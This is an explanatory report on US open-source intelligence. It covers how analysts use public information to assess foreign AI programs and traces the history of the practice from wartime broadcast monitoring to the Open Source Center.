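# Open-source intelligence reform and the tracking of foreign AI programs through public information

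## What open-source intelligence is, and what there is to know about a foreign AI program

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence that analysts produce entirely from information anyone can lawfully see, request or buy, such as newspapers, broadcasts, scientific papers, government tenders and commercial satellite images. The US government has produced it since 1941. US agencies and some universities and think tanks now use it to study other countries' artificial intelligence (AI) programs, above all China's. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called this critical. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had seemed to catch many policymakers completely off guard, even though commentary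 on its significance had been appearing in some open sources for months.

### Information, intelligence and secrets

*The INT of First Resort*, a 2024 strategy from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives the current official definition of OSINT as "intelligence derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that addresses a specific priority, requirement or gap. Because of the word "exclusively", a report based on ninety newspaper articles and one intercepted phone call is all-source analysis, not OSINT. OSINT also has to serve a purpose, so a folder of downloaded Chinese papers is only information until someone uses it to answer a question. The older statutory test, given in the Congressional Research Service's 2008 report *Open Source Intelligence (OSINT)*, adds that the answer has to reach the right audience in time.

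ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) defines publicly available information to include anything published, broadcast, online, or open to the public on request or by subscription. It also includes whatever a casual observer could see or hear, so someone who walks past a building site and counts the cooling units on the roof is collecting it. Commercially available information is data of a kind that vendors customarily sell, lease or license to private customers, including records from phones, cars and household appliances. The definition also includes data that a company knowingly and voluntarily supplies for a government's exclusive use. Some sources, such as subscription databases, fall into both categories.

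Secret collection gathers information that cannot be obtained by lawful public means. Its main forms are human intelligence, which comes from agents and other people with inside knowledge, and signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications. The ODNI framework's commercial category excludes data from human sources and data that the government gets by legal process. Information counts as open-source because of how it was obtained, regardless of its sensitivity. As the Congressional Research Service explained, agencies sometimes classify open material they have gathered, because the gathering could reveal their methods or what they are trying to learn. Agencies also pay for access to open-source data and for tools to sift it.

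Open-source software, which is software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse, is unrelated to OSINT despite the similar name. In *Debating Open Source*, Favere (2024) drew on fifteen years' experience in the CIA's open-source organisation and wrote that even professional colleagues' unfamiliarity with the basic terms prevents deeper conversation. Favere quotes an OSINT advocate who had sat through dozens of meetings in which a senior official asked what "open source" meant just as the discussion reached hard issues.

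### The DNI, the CIA and the functional manager

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the US intelligence community, which consists of 18 organisations, and is the President's principal adviser on intelligence. Congress created the post in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as DNI on 28 July 2026 by 51 votes to 47 (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026). In October he also took on the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). One official therefore oversees both the agencies that watch foreign AI and the White House's discussions of domestic technology policy.

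The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is one of the 18 agencies. It collects foreign intelligence by open and clandestine means, analyses it, and conducts covert action. Its director is also the community's "functional manager" for OSINT and for human intelligence. Under ODNI's *Functional Managers* (2009), a functional manager advises the DNI on one discipline across all the agencies, reports each year on its condition, and sets standards for training, reporting and tradecraft (working methods). The head of each agency remains responsible for its mission and money, and can complain to the DNI if a functional manager oversteps. The CIA director can therefore set training standards for the Army's open-source analysts, but cannot spend the Army's budget on training them.

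### Some AI vocabulary

A *model* is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the program is good at producing text, computer code, images or whatever else its makers want. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which for leading models is a number with more than 25 digits.

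*Chips* here are specialised processors that carry out huge numbers of such operations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best known of them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Training compute is the number of chips used in training multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed the engineers achieve, and the length of the training run. Companies also use chips to run finished models for customers and to try out ideas, so two companies with equal stocks may train very different models.

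If a company publishes a model's parameters, the model has *open weights*, and anyone can download, run and test it. Other companies keep the parameters private and let customers use the model over the internet. An open-weight model is publicly available information, so analysts can use it as raw material for OSINT, although "open" means different things in "open weights" and "open-source intelligence". A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given time. Because it moves quickly, a claim that a company is "at the frontier" needs a date.

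### Six questions about one program

"How advanced is China's AI?" sounds like one question. An analyst who tries to answer it soon finds at least six:

1. What can the program's released models do?
2. What can its unreleased models do?
3. How much computing power does it have?
4. Who works there?
5. What has the military put into use?
6. What do its leaders intend?

Released models are the easiest to judge from outside, because anyone can give them tasks and score the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's promises, likewise treats the approximate ability of a deployed system as relatively easy to infer, either by using it or by looking at its economic effects.

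Those tests cover only the models the company has chosen to release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from internally deployed ones, which do privileged tasks such as AI research inside the company and may or may not also be on sale. It warns that the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess. Outsiders have reason to expect such models. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether laboratories would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant suggested that a company might train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach the cheaper models that customers see. Twenty people's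 expectations are weak evidence, and participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money, leaks, and a culture of boasting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers stronger evidence about the present. It finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test most advanced models, and least about those used internally.

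Computing power leaves physical traces because somebody has to make the chips, ship them, house them and supply them with electricity, and each step can produce a record or a visible building. Yet even a perfect count of chips would not show how well the engineers use them. Papers and job advertisements can help identify a program's staff, but they are much less useful for finding out what those people are working on now.

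Military use is even harder to establish. A request for proposal, in which a buyer publishes what it wants and invites bids, is good evidence that the military wants a system. An award notice names the winning bidder, but neither document establishes that soldiers have ever used the system.

The best case for scepticism about OSINT has always concerned leaders' intentions. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service described a school of thought that open sources add context but rarely give insight into an adversary's plans, so most of the money should go to stealing secrets. The Director of Central Intelligence reportedly said in 2005, "I only have money to pay for secrets." Public evidence does allow informed judgments about intentions. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than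 pursue artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches people across almost all mental work. Chan may well be right, but a strong benchmark score would do little to settle the matter, because a program with either aim could produce one.

One source can therefore be useful for one of the six questions and no help with another. Joseph Nye, who ran the National Intelligence Council in the 1990s, called OSINT "the outer pieces of the jigsaw puzzle", necessary but never the whole. The comparison seems about right for unreleased models and for intentions, but it understates the value of OSINT for released models, especially those with open weights, because most of what there is to know about them is public.

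How much open sources can reveal also depends on whether a program is hidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how governments might police a ban on certain research, suggests that OSINT might detect rule-breakers who do not hide. For covert projects, it suggests human and signals intelligence, which states once used to look for secret weapons programs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise lists spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as ways to learn about a secret project's abilities.

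### Weighing a piece of evidence

Most public evidence about a foreign program neither proves a claim nor refutes it. It shifts the odds, and a standard rule of probability gives the size of the shift:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the chance that a hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The prior odds are the analyst's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true divided by its probability if H is false, or P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H). A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

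Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an army unit already uses an AI model to plan its supply convoys. She starts at 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25 (all numbers here are invented). Then she finds a request for proposal in which the unit asks for software of this kind. She estimates that 60 per cent of units with such a system would have published a notice like it at some point, and so would 20 per cent of units without one, because some want the software but do not have it and others had a project that failed. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3. Her odds rise to 0.75, which is a probability of about 43 per cent. The notice has more than doubled the probability, but it is still more likely than not that the unit has no such system.

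Next, a newspaper reports the notice. The newspaper relied only on the notice and would have run the same story whether or not the hypothesis was true, so the ratio for the story is 1 rather than 3, and the odds don't change. An analyst can multiply successive ratios only if she calculates each one given the evidence already counted. Otherwise, she could become almost certain of a hypothesis by counting repeated reports of a single document.

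The figure most likely to be wrong is the second 20 per cent, the share of units without a system that publish such a notice anyway. If the true rate is 40 per cent, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the final probability to about 27 per cent. To measure that rate, someone would have to take a group of units known to have no system and count how many had published a notice. Finding no notice would be evidence that a unit has no system, as long as the unit's notices still reach the public.

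### Lower bounds and best estimates

A lower bound is a figure that the true value cannot fall below. A best estimate is the figure the analyst thinks is closest to the true value, which may be higher or lower. Suppose a company releases a model that solves 70 per cent of the tasks in a difficult benchmark. If the company made the model itself, and the answers were not in its training data, the score is a lower bound on how good a model the company can build.

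A best estimate has to add something for whatever the company has not released, and how much to add depends on how far ahead its internal models usually are. Someone who treats the 70 per cent as the best estimate can only underestimate the company. Further tests of the same model make the lower bound more secure, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how far above it the company is.

Readers can make the opposite mistake with upper bounds, by treating a maximum as an estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could enforce an international agreement on AI, considers how many chips someone could gather in a hidden facility. It puts total production at 20.2 million chips and traces 15.7 million of them to their corporate owners. The remaining 4.5 million is an upper bound only if the production figure is right and the known owners are hiding nothing. The study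 judges that much of this remainder could probably be traced too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. It presents this lower figure, which is partly arithmetic and partly judgement, as a rough bound. The figure doesn't imply that somebody has a secret cluster of a million chips, since the missing chips could just as well be spread across thousands of ordinary server rooms. The study concludes that hiding even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though nobody can rule it out with full confidence.

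## Broadcast monitoring and foreign scientific literature, 1941–2004

The US government set up its first official service for monitoring foreign broadcasts in 1941, largely because Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary of state, feared that war would close American embassies. He thought that foreign radio could replace some of their reporting, and took the idea to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated domestic radio. The commission received money for the new service on 26 February 1941. After two changes of name, the service became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS). The best account of its war years is Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945* (2001), an article in the CIA's journal.

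### How FBIS worked

FBIS opened its first bureau outside Washington on 1 October 1941, in a farmhouse in Portland, Oregon, to monitor Japanese broadcasts. A second, in Kingsville, Texas, began listening to Latin America two months later. In December FBIS also began a partnership with the BBC, which had monitored foreign radio since shortly after the First World War, and it kept a bureau in London. Monitors transcribed and translated broadcasts, and FBIS published the translations in a Daily Report from 18 November 1941. Analysts wrote separate reports on how each government's propaganda was changing. Urgent news went straight to officials. When Marshal Badoglio announced Italy's surrender in September 1943, FBIS told its government clients who was speaking and what was happening before he had finished.

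The hardest part of broadcast monitoring was finding people who could do it. A monitor had to make out speech through static, recognise military terms and political slogans, and translate it all into good English. In late 1942 FBIS sent Mary Mueller, a manager in its translation division, to recruit Japanese speakers in the camps where the government was holding Japanese Americans. She interviewed 174 people, tested 100 and found 22 well qualified. Five of the best accepted jobs, but at least one of them went to another agency before starting. The general in charge of West Coast defence did not want Japanese Americans back on the coast even as government employees, and as a result many of them worked from Denver. Language remained a constraint long after the war. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service reported that OSINT's supporters believed knowledge of a language and culture matters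 as much as the material itself.

FBIS's customers included the State Department, the War Department and the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the main civilian spy agency of the war. It had a special telephone line to the White House. Nelson Rockefeller, who ran the government's Latin American information work, used transcripts from Kingsville to write propaganda. Charles Fah, who headed the OSS's Far Eastern section, called Japanese broadcasts the "most extensive single source available" on events in Japan and its conquered territories since the war began. Fah asked for more coverage in the same letter, so some flattery is likely, but he was probably right, since the United States had no embassy in Tokyo.

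Almost everything FBIS heard was propaganda, and its analysts learned most by comparing one week's propaganda with another's. In their first analytic report, which came out on 6 December 1941, they noted that Japanese radio had become more hostile and that, unlike in earlier periods of tension, "Radio Tokyo makes no peace appeals". Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The analysts had spotted a real change, partly by noticing the lack of peace appeals, but the passage Mercado quotes gives no place or date for an attack.

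Broadcasters sometimes revealed technical details. On 31 May 1945 a Japanese station in Singapore explained how Japan's balloon bombs crossed the Pacific: a barometric device dropped a sandbag each time the balloon sank to a certain height, and released the bomb once the sandbags were gone. A propagandist could have invented this, so the broadcast was most useful to someone who could compare it with other evidence. Early in the war, Brigadier General Raymond Lee of Army intelligence had praised the service as a check on information from elsewhere.

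### From radio to Soviet journals

The War Department took over FBIS after the war, and it moved into the new CIA in 1947. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Foreign Broadcast Information Service*, the service grew to nearly 20 listening posts, added foreign newspapers and magazines to its coverage in 1967, and began selling its daily reports to the public by subscription in 1974. Some material remained for government use only.

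Most Soviet science was in print, but few American scientists read Russian. In 1953 the National Science Foundation and the Atomic Energy Commission set up a centre to translate articles from Russian journals, as Physics Today's *Scientific translations* (1953) reported. In 1957 a group of federal agencies that needed translations of books, newspapers and articles founded the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), according to the National Research Council's *Language and Machines* (1966). JPRS formally belonged to the Commerce Department, but the Center for Research Libraries' *Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), 1957-1994* describes it as acting as a unit within the CIA. It paid private contractors who knew both the language and the subject. It translated mostly scientific work at first and more politics and social science later, eventually producing about four million pages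 in more than 130,000 reports.

Nobody could translate everything, so readers depended on indexes and abstracts to find what mattered. The CIA kept a card index of Soviet scientific institutions, compiled from the literature. *Exploitation of Russian Scientific Literature*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes this index and the abstracting services, which usually summarised a paper six to eighteen months after it came out. That was fast enough for learning which institutes worked on which subjects, but much too slow for warning of a particular event.

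### Flyorov and the missing papers

A Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, drew the most famous inference from scientific journals, and it concerned an American program. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without anything striking it. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. He came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb. *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical note from Scientific Russia, tells the story, and the Nuclear Museum also dates his letters to Stalin and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov to 1942.

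A lack of papers on a subject means little unless scientists used to publish on it regularly, as they did on nuclear fission. In 1939 the American journal *Physical Review* printed two papers on neutrons from uranium within a few pages of each other, one from Enrico Fermi's group and one by Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn. *Scientists with a secret*, a Physics Today history of physicists' attempts to keep fission research quiet, cites both. If papers on such an active subject stopped appearing three years later, there had to be a reason.

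A secret bomb project was one possible reason for the missing fission papers, but there were others. During the war TIME reported that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was not secret. It also reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all scientific publications, to keep data of even indirect military significance from the enemy. So the silence was partly public knowledge, and it was weaker evidence of a bomb project than the legend suggests. Under a rule that broad, cautious editors would have held back fission papers whether the Americans were building a bomb or merely thought that one might be possible. In the previous section's terms, the missing papers had a high likelihood ratio for "the Americans think fission may matter in war" and a lower one for "the Americans are building a bomb". Flyorov's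 conclusion was correct, but it went further than his evidence. Anyone who finds a gap in Chinese sources today likewise has to distinguish a belief that a technology may matter from a program to build it.

Moscow had also received warnings before his letter. Soviet intelligence reported large British and American efforts to build a fission weapon soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, credits those secret reports with raising the Kremlin's interest in its own nuclear scientists, and Kurchatov was put in charge of the Soviet project. Soviet scientists could also see the military possibilities without the clue of missing papers. Victor Maslov wrote to the defence commissar about military uses of atomic energy in February 1941, in the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*. Even Scientific Russia says that Flyorov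 was recalled from the front in 1943 after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. His letter may have helped, but the case for reading foreign journals shouldn't rest on the claim that it started the Soviet bomb.

### What the Soviet Union said before Sputnik

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, followed years of public Soviet statements. In December 1953 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences said a satellite was becoming practical. In April 1955 the Soviet Union announced a commission on interplanetary communication, and that summer it said it would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. In the summer of 1957 a Soviet scientist told the press that the launch would come "in the next few months". Sputnik went up on 4 October.

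*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) uses declassified files to trace CIA analysts' estimates of when the Soviet Union could launch a satellite. In a National Intelligence Estimate of December 1955, the US intelligence agencies formally judged that it could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific office thought that late 1956 or early 1957 was possible if Moscow spared no expense. In March 1957 another estimate said that the Soviet Union could do it that year. CIA director Allen Dulles briefed President Eisenhower and the National Security Council several times.

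These estimates drew on more than public statements. A list of key Soviet statements that CIA staff compiled in 1956 included items classified up to Secret, and analysts also used what they knew of Soviet missiles. The public statements could be misleading. In April 1956 the CIA reported a remark by Leonid Sedov, whom it regarded as the program's lead scientist, that the satellites might not be ready during the Geophysical Year. Analysts couldn't tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to make the Americans relax. When Soviet delegates at a conference were asked about announcing the launch date, they replied that American radar would spot the satellite within minutes. CIA analysts took this as a sign that the launch would be from Kapustin Yar, a missile range that US radar watched. Sputnik was launched from another range, Tyuratam, where a U-2 spy plane had found missile activity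 by May 1957.

Nobody in Washington had a firm date for the launch. According to a report of 17 July, a Soviet scientist had correctly told a colleague that it would be in September or October. But on 30 September the CIA published a report from a scientific conference in Washington that suggested no launch was imminent, because a Soviet delegate had said the satellite was still undergoing tests. The Soviet Union launched it on the conference's last day. Ryan and Keeley distinguish strategic warning, that an event is likely within some period, from tactical warning, which gives its date. They argue that the CIA supplied strategic warning, so the charge of intelligence failure is wrong.

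That defence, in the CIA's own journal, seems fair up to a point. But according to the agency's 1958 review, analysts had been proud of their estimate of what the Soviet Union could do, yet "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." Another internal review found that the March 1957 estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts.

Better warning might not have changed much. CIA officials had urged a faster American program since 1954, partly for the prestige of being first. The administration chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which would not be ready before 1958, over an Army proposal that could have flown a year earlier. Eisenhower preferred a scientific satellite separate from military missiles, and he didn't think he was in a race. The public was shocked because hardly anyone outside the government had put the Soviet announcements together, and the few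 members of Congress the CIA had briefed were not in a position to explain them.

### The 1990s and the Aspin-Brown Commission

By the 1990s, intelligence agencies could get hold of foreign publications but struggled to keep up with them. The amount of open-source information inside the CIA grew tenfold in four years. At the same time, the end of the Cold War brought staff cuts in virtually every intelligence agency. Even so, salaries left too little money for new technology. These findings come from *Preparing for the 21st Century*, published on 1 March 1996 by the Commission on the Roles and Capabilities of the United States Intelligence Community. Congress created the commission in 1994, and it is known as the Aspin-Brown Commission after its two successive chairmen. The report's *Executive Summary* describes the cuts across the agencies but gives no separate figure for FBIS.

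The Director of Central Intelligence, who then led the intelligence agencies, set up an office in 1992 to coordinate open-source work, and a new network gave CIA analysts more than 1,200 publications online. But the commission found that analysts had only limited access to open-source databases and called the effort to provide them "inexplicably slow". It wrote that an adequate computer system to connect analysts with open sources "does not appear to exist", and it wanted such a system to be a top priority for funding. Some later accounts also quote the commission as calling access to open sources "severely deficient", but that phrase does not appear in *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the chapter that deals with the subject.

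The commission also ran an impromptu test on a current security question, comparing what it could gather from open sources alone with what the intelligence agencies provided. The open sources produced a lot of material, on some points more detailed than the agencies' own. But this material took longer to gather, needed checking, and missed many aspects that mattered to policymakers. One question is a very small sample, but the result is evidence against both popular positions, that open sources can replace secret ones and that they add only background.

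Progress stayed slow. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2003 estimate that analysts got only three to five per cent of their open-source information from the internet. Its possible explanations include poor tools, tight deadlines, and the internet not being the best source for what analysts needed.

### What Congress did in 2004

The 9/11 Commission gave open sources very little space in its 2004 report. Its proposed organisation chart for the intelligence agencies included a new open-source body, but the report did not explain what the body would do. Later writers have called it an agency, while the Congressional Research Service describes it as a centre within the CIA. Commissioners reportedly thought open sources were important but ran out of time to explore them.

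Congress took up the idea in section 1052 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which became law on 17 December. The section expressed the non-binding "sense of Congress" that the new Director of National Intelligence (DNI) should establish a centre to coordinate the collection, analysis and distribution of open-source intelligence. It also asked the DNI to report by 30 June 2005 on whether a centre was advisable.

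One part of the section was binding. The U.S. Code's *Requirement for efficient use by intelligence community of open-source intelligence* (2004) states that the DNI "shall ensure" that the agencies make "efficient and effective use" of open-source information and analysis. The provision is a single sentence and sets no budget, staffing level or test of effectiveness. A DNI could therefore have complied without building anything new. Before the June deadline, however, the commission investigating the Iraq weapons failure also recommended an open-source centre at the CIA.

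## The Open Source Center, 2005–2015

The WMD Commission, which investigated the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, reported on 31 March 2005. It found that intelligence agencies had gathered almost no useful information on those weapons from agents, satellites or intercepted communications. Three of its 74 recommendations concerned open sources. The main one, in the report's *Collection* chapter, was that the DNI should create an Open Source Directorate in the CIA.

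FBIS still covered foreign press and broadcasts, but no agency had a wider program for collecting material from the internet. Many online newspapers stayed up for only a short time, and the commission wanted the directorate, at a minimum, to save many or most of them, whatever their language.

The commission's reasons for using open sources were mostly practical. Analysts often had to switch to a country they knew little about, and secret reports on a topic could be few and easy to misread without context. Officials could cite open sources to defend a judgment in public without exposing an agent, and a stored archive would let analysts see how a society changed over the years. The commission also argued that advanced research, once confined to large government facilities, now went on in small groups in office parks or garages, where traditional spying might miss it. Public material might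 be the "only window" into such work. That description only partly fits today's AI companies, since they also need enormous data centres.

The commission wanted a separate directorate because it thought that agencies would never use open sources effectively without an institutional "champion". It admitted that this might create one more collection specialty, and hoped that the directorate would eventually become unnecessary. It also doubted that a new organisation would be enough. In its *Analysis* chapter, it reported that analysts who routinely received secret material too often considered unclassified reporting less important. Analysts with low-priority subjects did use open sources, but largely because secret collectors gave them little help. The commission therefore recommended training about 50 specialists, whom it called "evange-analysts", and placing them in offices willing to experiment.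 Its third recommendation was software that could sort large volumes of foreign text before anyone translated it.

### Who owned the Center and who ran it

On 8 November 2005, John Negroponte, the first DNI, and Porter Goss, the CIA director, announced the DNI Open Source Center. Negroponte called it "the centerpiece of my response" to the commission, according to ODNI's press release (2005). The CIA's release (2005) gave 1 November as the effective date. Goss described the Center as a "major strategic initiative".

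The commission had asked for a CIA directorate, but Negroponte instead created a center that belonged to the DNI, sat inside the CIA and took over FBIS. Michael Hayden, then Negroponte's deputy and later CIA director, explained the choice in his *Director's Remarks at the DNI Open Source Conference 2008* (2008). The small group planning the new intelligence community had made the Center one of its three main objectives for the first year. They considered other arrangements but chose the CIA because FBIS was already there and had the collectors, analysts, databases and training.

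ODNI issued the detailed rules on 11 July 2006 in Intelligence Community Directive 301, *National Open Source Enterprise*. The DNI's assistant deputy for open source set strategy and policy, and evaluated open-source work across the agencies. As the Center's "executive agent", the CIA director ran it on the DNI's behalf, using the CIA's legal powers. He also spent its budget, but needed the DNI's approval to move money to anything else. The Center's director reported to the deputy director of the CIA and had two deputies, at least one of whom had to come from another agency.

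The directive also required each of the other agencies to appoint an open-source coordinator, share its open-source material unless a law, a contract or the DNI forbade it, and consult the assistant deputy before acquiring a major new tool. A committee of senior executives from across the government was to recommend priorities and write standards for checking sources.

This gave one official authority over policy and another control of the staff. Hayden said that one of his first acts as CIA director was to have the Center's director report directly to him, and that by 2008 the Center's director was attending the CIA's senior staff meetings three days a week. That probably helped the Center get attention inside the CIA. It also made the Center look more like part of the CIA, although the directive had tried to make it a service for everyone.

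### Naquin and Jardines

Douglas Naquin, the Center's first director, joined FBIS in 1979, served four tours overseas, helped run the CIA's information technology, and was head of FBIS when the Center replaced it. Eliot Jardines, the first assistant deputy DNI for open source, had served in military intelligence and then founded a company that sold open-source research, according to ODNI's *Senior Leadership Positions Announced* (2005). Secrecy News (2005), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, called him "a fairly junior figure". That may have mattered because his job involved directing large agencies.

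Jardines had told a House subcommittee in June 2005 that agencies treated open-source work as an extra duty for analysts, though no one would ask analysts to collect their own signals intelligence. The comparison is a little unfair, because an analyst can read a newspaper without the equipment that signals collection requires. It is much fairer when the newspaper is in a language the analyst can't read, such as Pashto, or when there are a thousand newspapers to cover.

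Jardines wanted open sources to be the "source of first resort", and his superior had told him to make sure each of the 16 agencies then in the intelligence community could exploit them. In his *Remarks and Q&A by the Assistant Deputy Director of National Intelligence* (2007), he said he was creating open-source posts in several agencies and developing a professional certificate. He also repeated a favourite statistic of the field, Allen Dulles's 1947 estimate that open sources could supply over 80 per cent of the information needed to guide national policy. The diplomat George Kennan later put it at 95 per cent. These figures are closer to slogans than measurements, because nobody has a list of all the information that policy requires. The share that open sources can't supply might also be the most important.

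Jardines had a better argument in the story of Berthold Jacob, a German journalist who worked out the structure of the new German army in the 1930s from provincial newspapers. Reports of military funerals named the senior officers present and their units. Christening notices did the same for middle-ranking officers, and wedding and graduation notices for junior ones. The Gestapo kidnapped Jacob in March 1935, convinced that he had a source high in the army, and released him six months later. Jardines also credited him with uncovering the Nazis' intentions. Newspaper notices are good evidence of an army's size and commanders, but on their own they are much weaker evidence of its leaders' plans.

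### Collection, analysis, training and shared technology

The Center continued and expanded FBIS's monitoring. By 2008 it was supplying the White House Situation Room with more than 340 live television feeds and downloading hundreds of newspapers and journals a day. It also drew on outside experts. In his *Remarks and Q&A by the Director of the Open Source Center* (2007), Naquin mentioned a private analyst who gave the Center two or three days' notice of new al-Qaeda videos, and experts at Boston University who blogged for it about China. Dozier (2011), an Associated Press reporter who visited the Center, wrote in *AP Exclusive* that by 2011 its staff were following up to five million tweets a day. CIA officials told her that no reporter had visited before. The Center had several hundred analysts, but the exact number was classified.

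Naquin said there was too much material to finish collecting before analysis began, so his staff started from the question they wanted to answer. Riots in Bangkok in April and May 2010 tested this approach. The riots trapped many local reporters and little news got out, but people posted many accounts of events on Twitter and Facebook. Center staff compared these with the few available news reports, watched which users corrected others' mistakes, and settled on 12 to 15 people they could trust. The Center's deputy director, who was in the embassy at the time, told Dozier that this work produced about two-thirds of the reports the embassy sent to Washington during the crisis. That figure doesn't measure the reports' accuracy, but checking each user against independent reporting was a sound method, and the Center could apply it within hours.

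The method was weaker when the Center used Twitter to measure public opinion. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, analysts sorted tweets by language because they could not reliably tell where each one came from. Most tweets in Urdu and Chinese were negative. But China had blocked Twitter in 2009, so people who tweeted in Chinese either lived elsewhere or had bypassed the block, and neither group represents the Chinese public. Naquin acknowledged that the results might over-represent "the urban elite", and the Center was comparing them with opinion polls. After a speech by President Obama on the Middle East, tweets in several languages were mostly hostile. News organisations and analysts using secret sources reached the same conclusion a few days later.

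Training was the most straightforward way to help other agencies. In 2007 the Center offered about a dozen courses and had just tried out an introductory one. By 2008 almost half the students at its Open Source Academy came from outside the CIA, and they included soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Center also lent officers to other agencies to advise them and learn what they wanted to know. Naquin expected about half of the Center's long-run value to come from helping others and half from its own collection and reports.

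The shared technology was mainly a website, OpenSource.gov. In September 2006 a National Security Agency staff newsletter, which The Intercept's *OpenSource.gov* (2019) made public, recommended the site as a source of congressional research, think-tank reports and academic journals. Two years later nearly 15,000 people in government used it regularly, and it carried material from more than 100 other organisations. In 2008 the DNI's office also introduced OSCAR, a system that passed analysts' requests to whoever could best answer them. Dan Butler, by then Jardines's acting successor, described OSCAR in ODNI's *Transcripts from the DNI Open Source Conference 2008* (2008).

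Copyright made sharing harder. Naquin wanted agencies to buy database access jointly, as groups of libraries do, instead of having six agencies each buy the same database. Vendors were used to selling to each organisation separately and had an incentive to continue. The public had access to less of the Center's work than government staff did, because the Center left public sales to the Commerce Department, which negotiated with the copyright holders. The Federation of American Scientists (2008) complained that only a small fraction of the Center's work was on sale, for a substantial subscription fee, while other ways of following foreign news were multiplying. It concluded that the Center's net value to the public had fallen while its value to the government had grown.

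### Some surviving reports

The Center did not normally release its finished reports. Outsiders know some of them from collections such as the Federation of American Scientists' *Open Source Center* page, which lists about fifty documents. Many are guides to a country's newspapers, broadcasters or websites. These documents give some idea of what the Center could do, but they are poor evidence of the quality of its typical report because they are only the ones that happened to become public.

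*Recent Worldwide Research on Animal Pox Viruses*, of January 2008, was mainly the work of Alfred Steinberg of the MITRE Corporation, a contractor. He surveyed published research on relatives of the smallpox virus and found that dozens of countries were doing it. The subject mattered because most Americans no longer had protection against smallpox, and because someone might engineer a more dangerous pox virus. The Federation of American Scientists' *Survey of Pox Virus Research* quotes Steinberg as saying that many people feared several countries had secretly kept samples of smallpox itself. His method could not settle whether they had, because a laboratory hiding smallpox would not publish papers about it. A survey of publications can show which countries have researchers with the relevant skills, but most of those researchers will have ordinary scientific reasons for their work.

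The report was unclassified but hard to obtain. In *Wanted*, Aftergood (2008) described asking the DNI's office for a copy. The office passed his request to the CIA, which did not reply for months, so he asked readers to send him one. He eventually got a copy, though not from the government. Most of the scientists who could have checked the report, a review of public science on a public health risk, therefore had no access to it.

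Two reports on North Korea used FBIS's old method of watching for changes in propaganda. On 11 February 2009 the Center published an analysis headed "North Korean Media Campaign Signals Possible Near-Term Launch", and North Korea launched a long-range rocket on 5 April. In May 2009 another report found signs in the country's media of long-term planning for a hereditary successor, and Kim Jong Un took over from his father in December 2011. Both reports look good in hindsight, but to judge the method we would also need any reports that pointed to launches or successions that didn't happen.

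An October 2011 government report covered Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, whose annual report had for the first time given details of its directors and supervisory board. The government report was a small but useful piece of work that noted the new disclosure and recorded the names.

### How well it worked

In 2010, after five years in charge, Naquin said, "We've made progress, but we're still nascent," according to Nextgov's *Open source online intelligence mining still in infancy, official says*. He thought agencies were working together more and saving money on training and technology, but that his staff needed to get out of their cubicles. At the same event, Chet Lunner, a former Homeland Security official, warned the government against trusting too much of what it read online.

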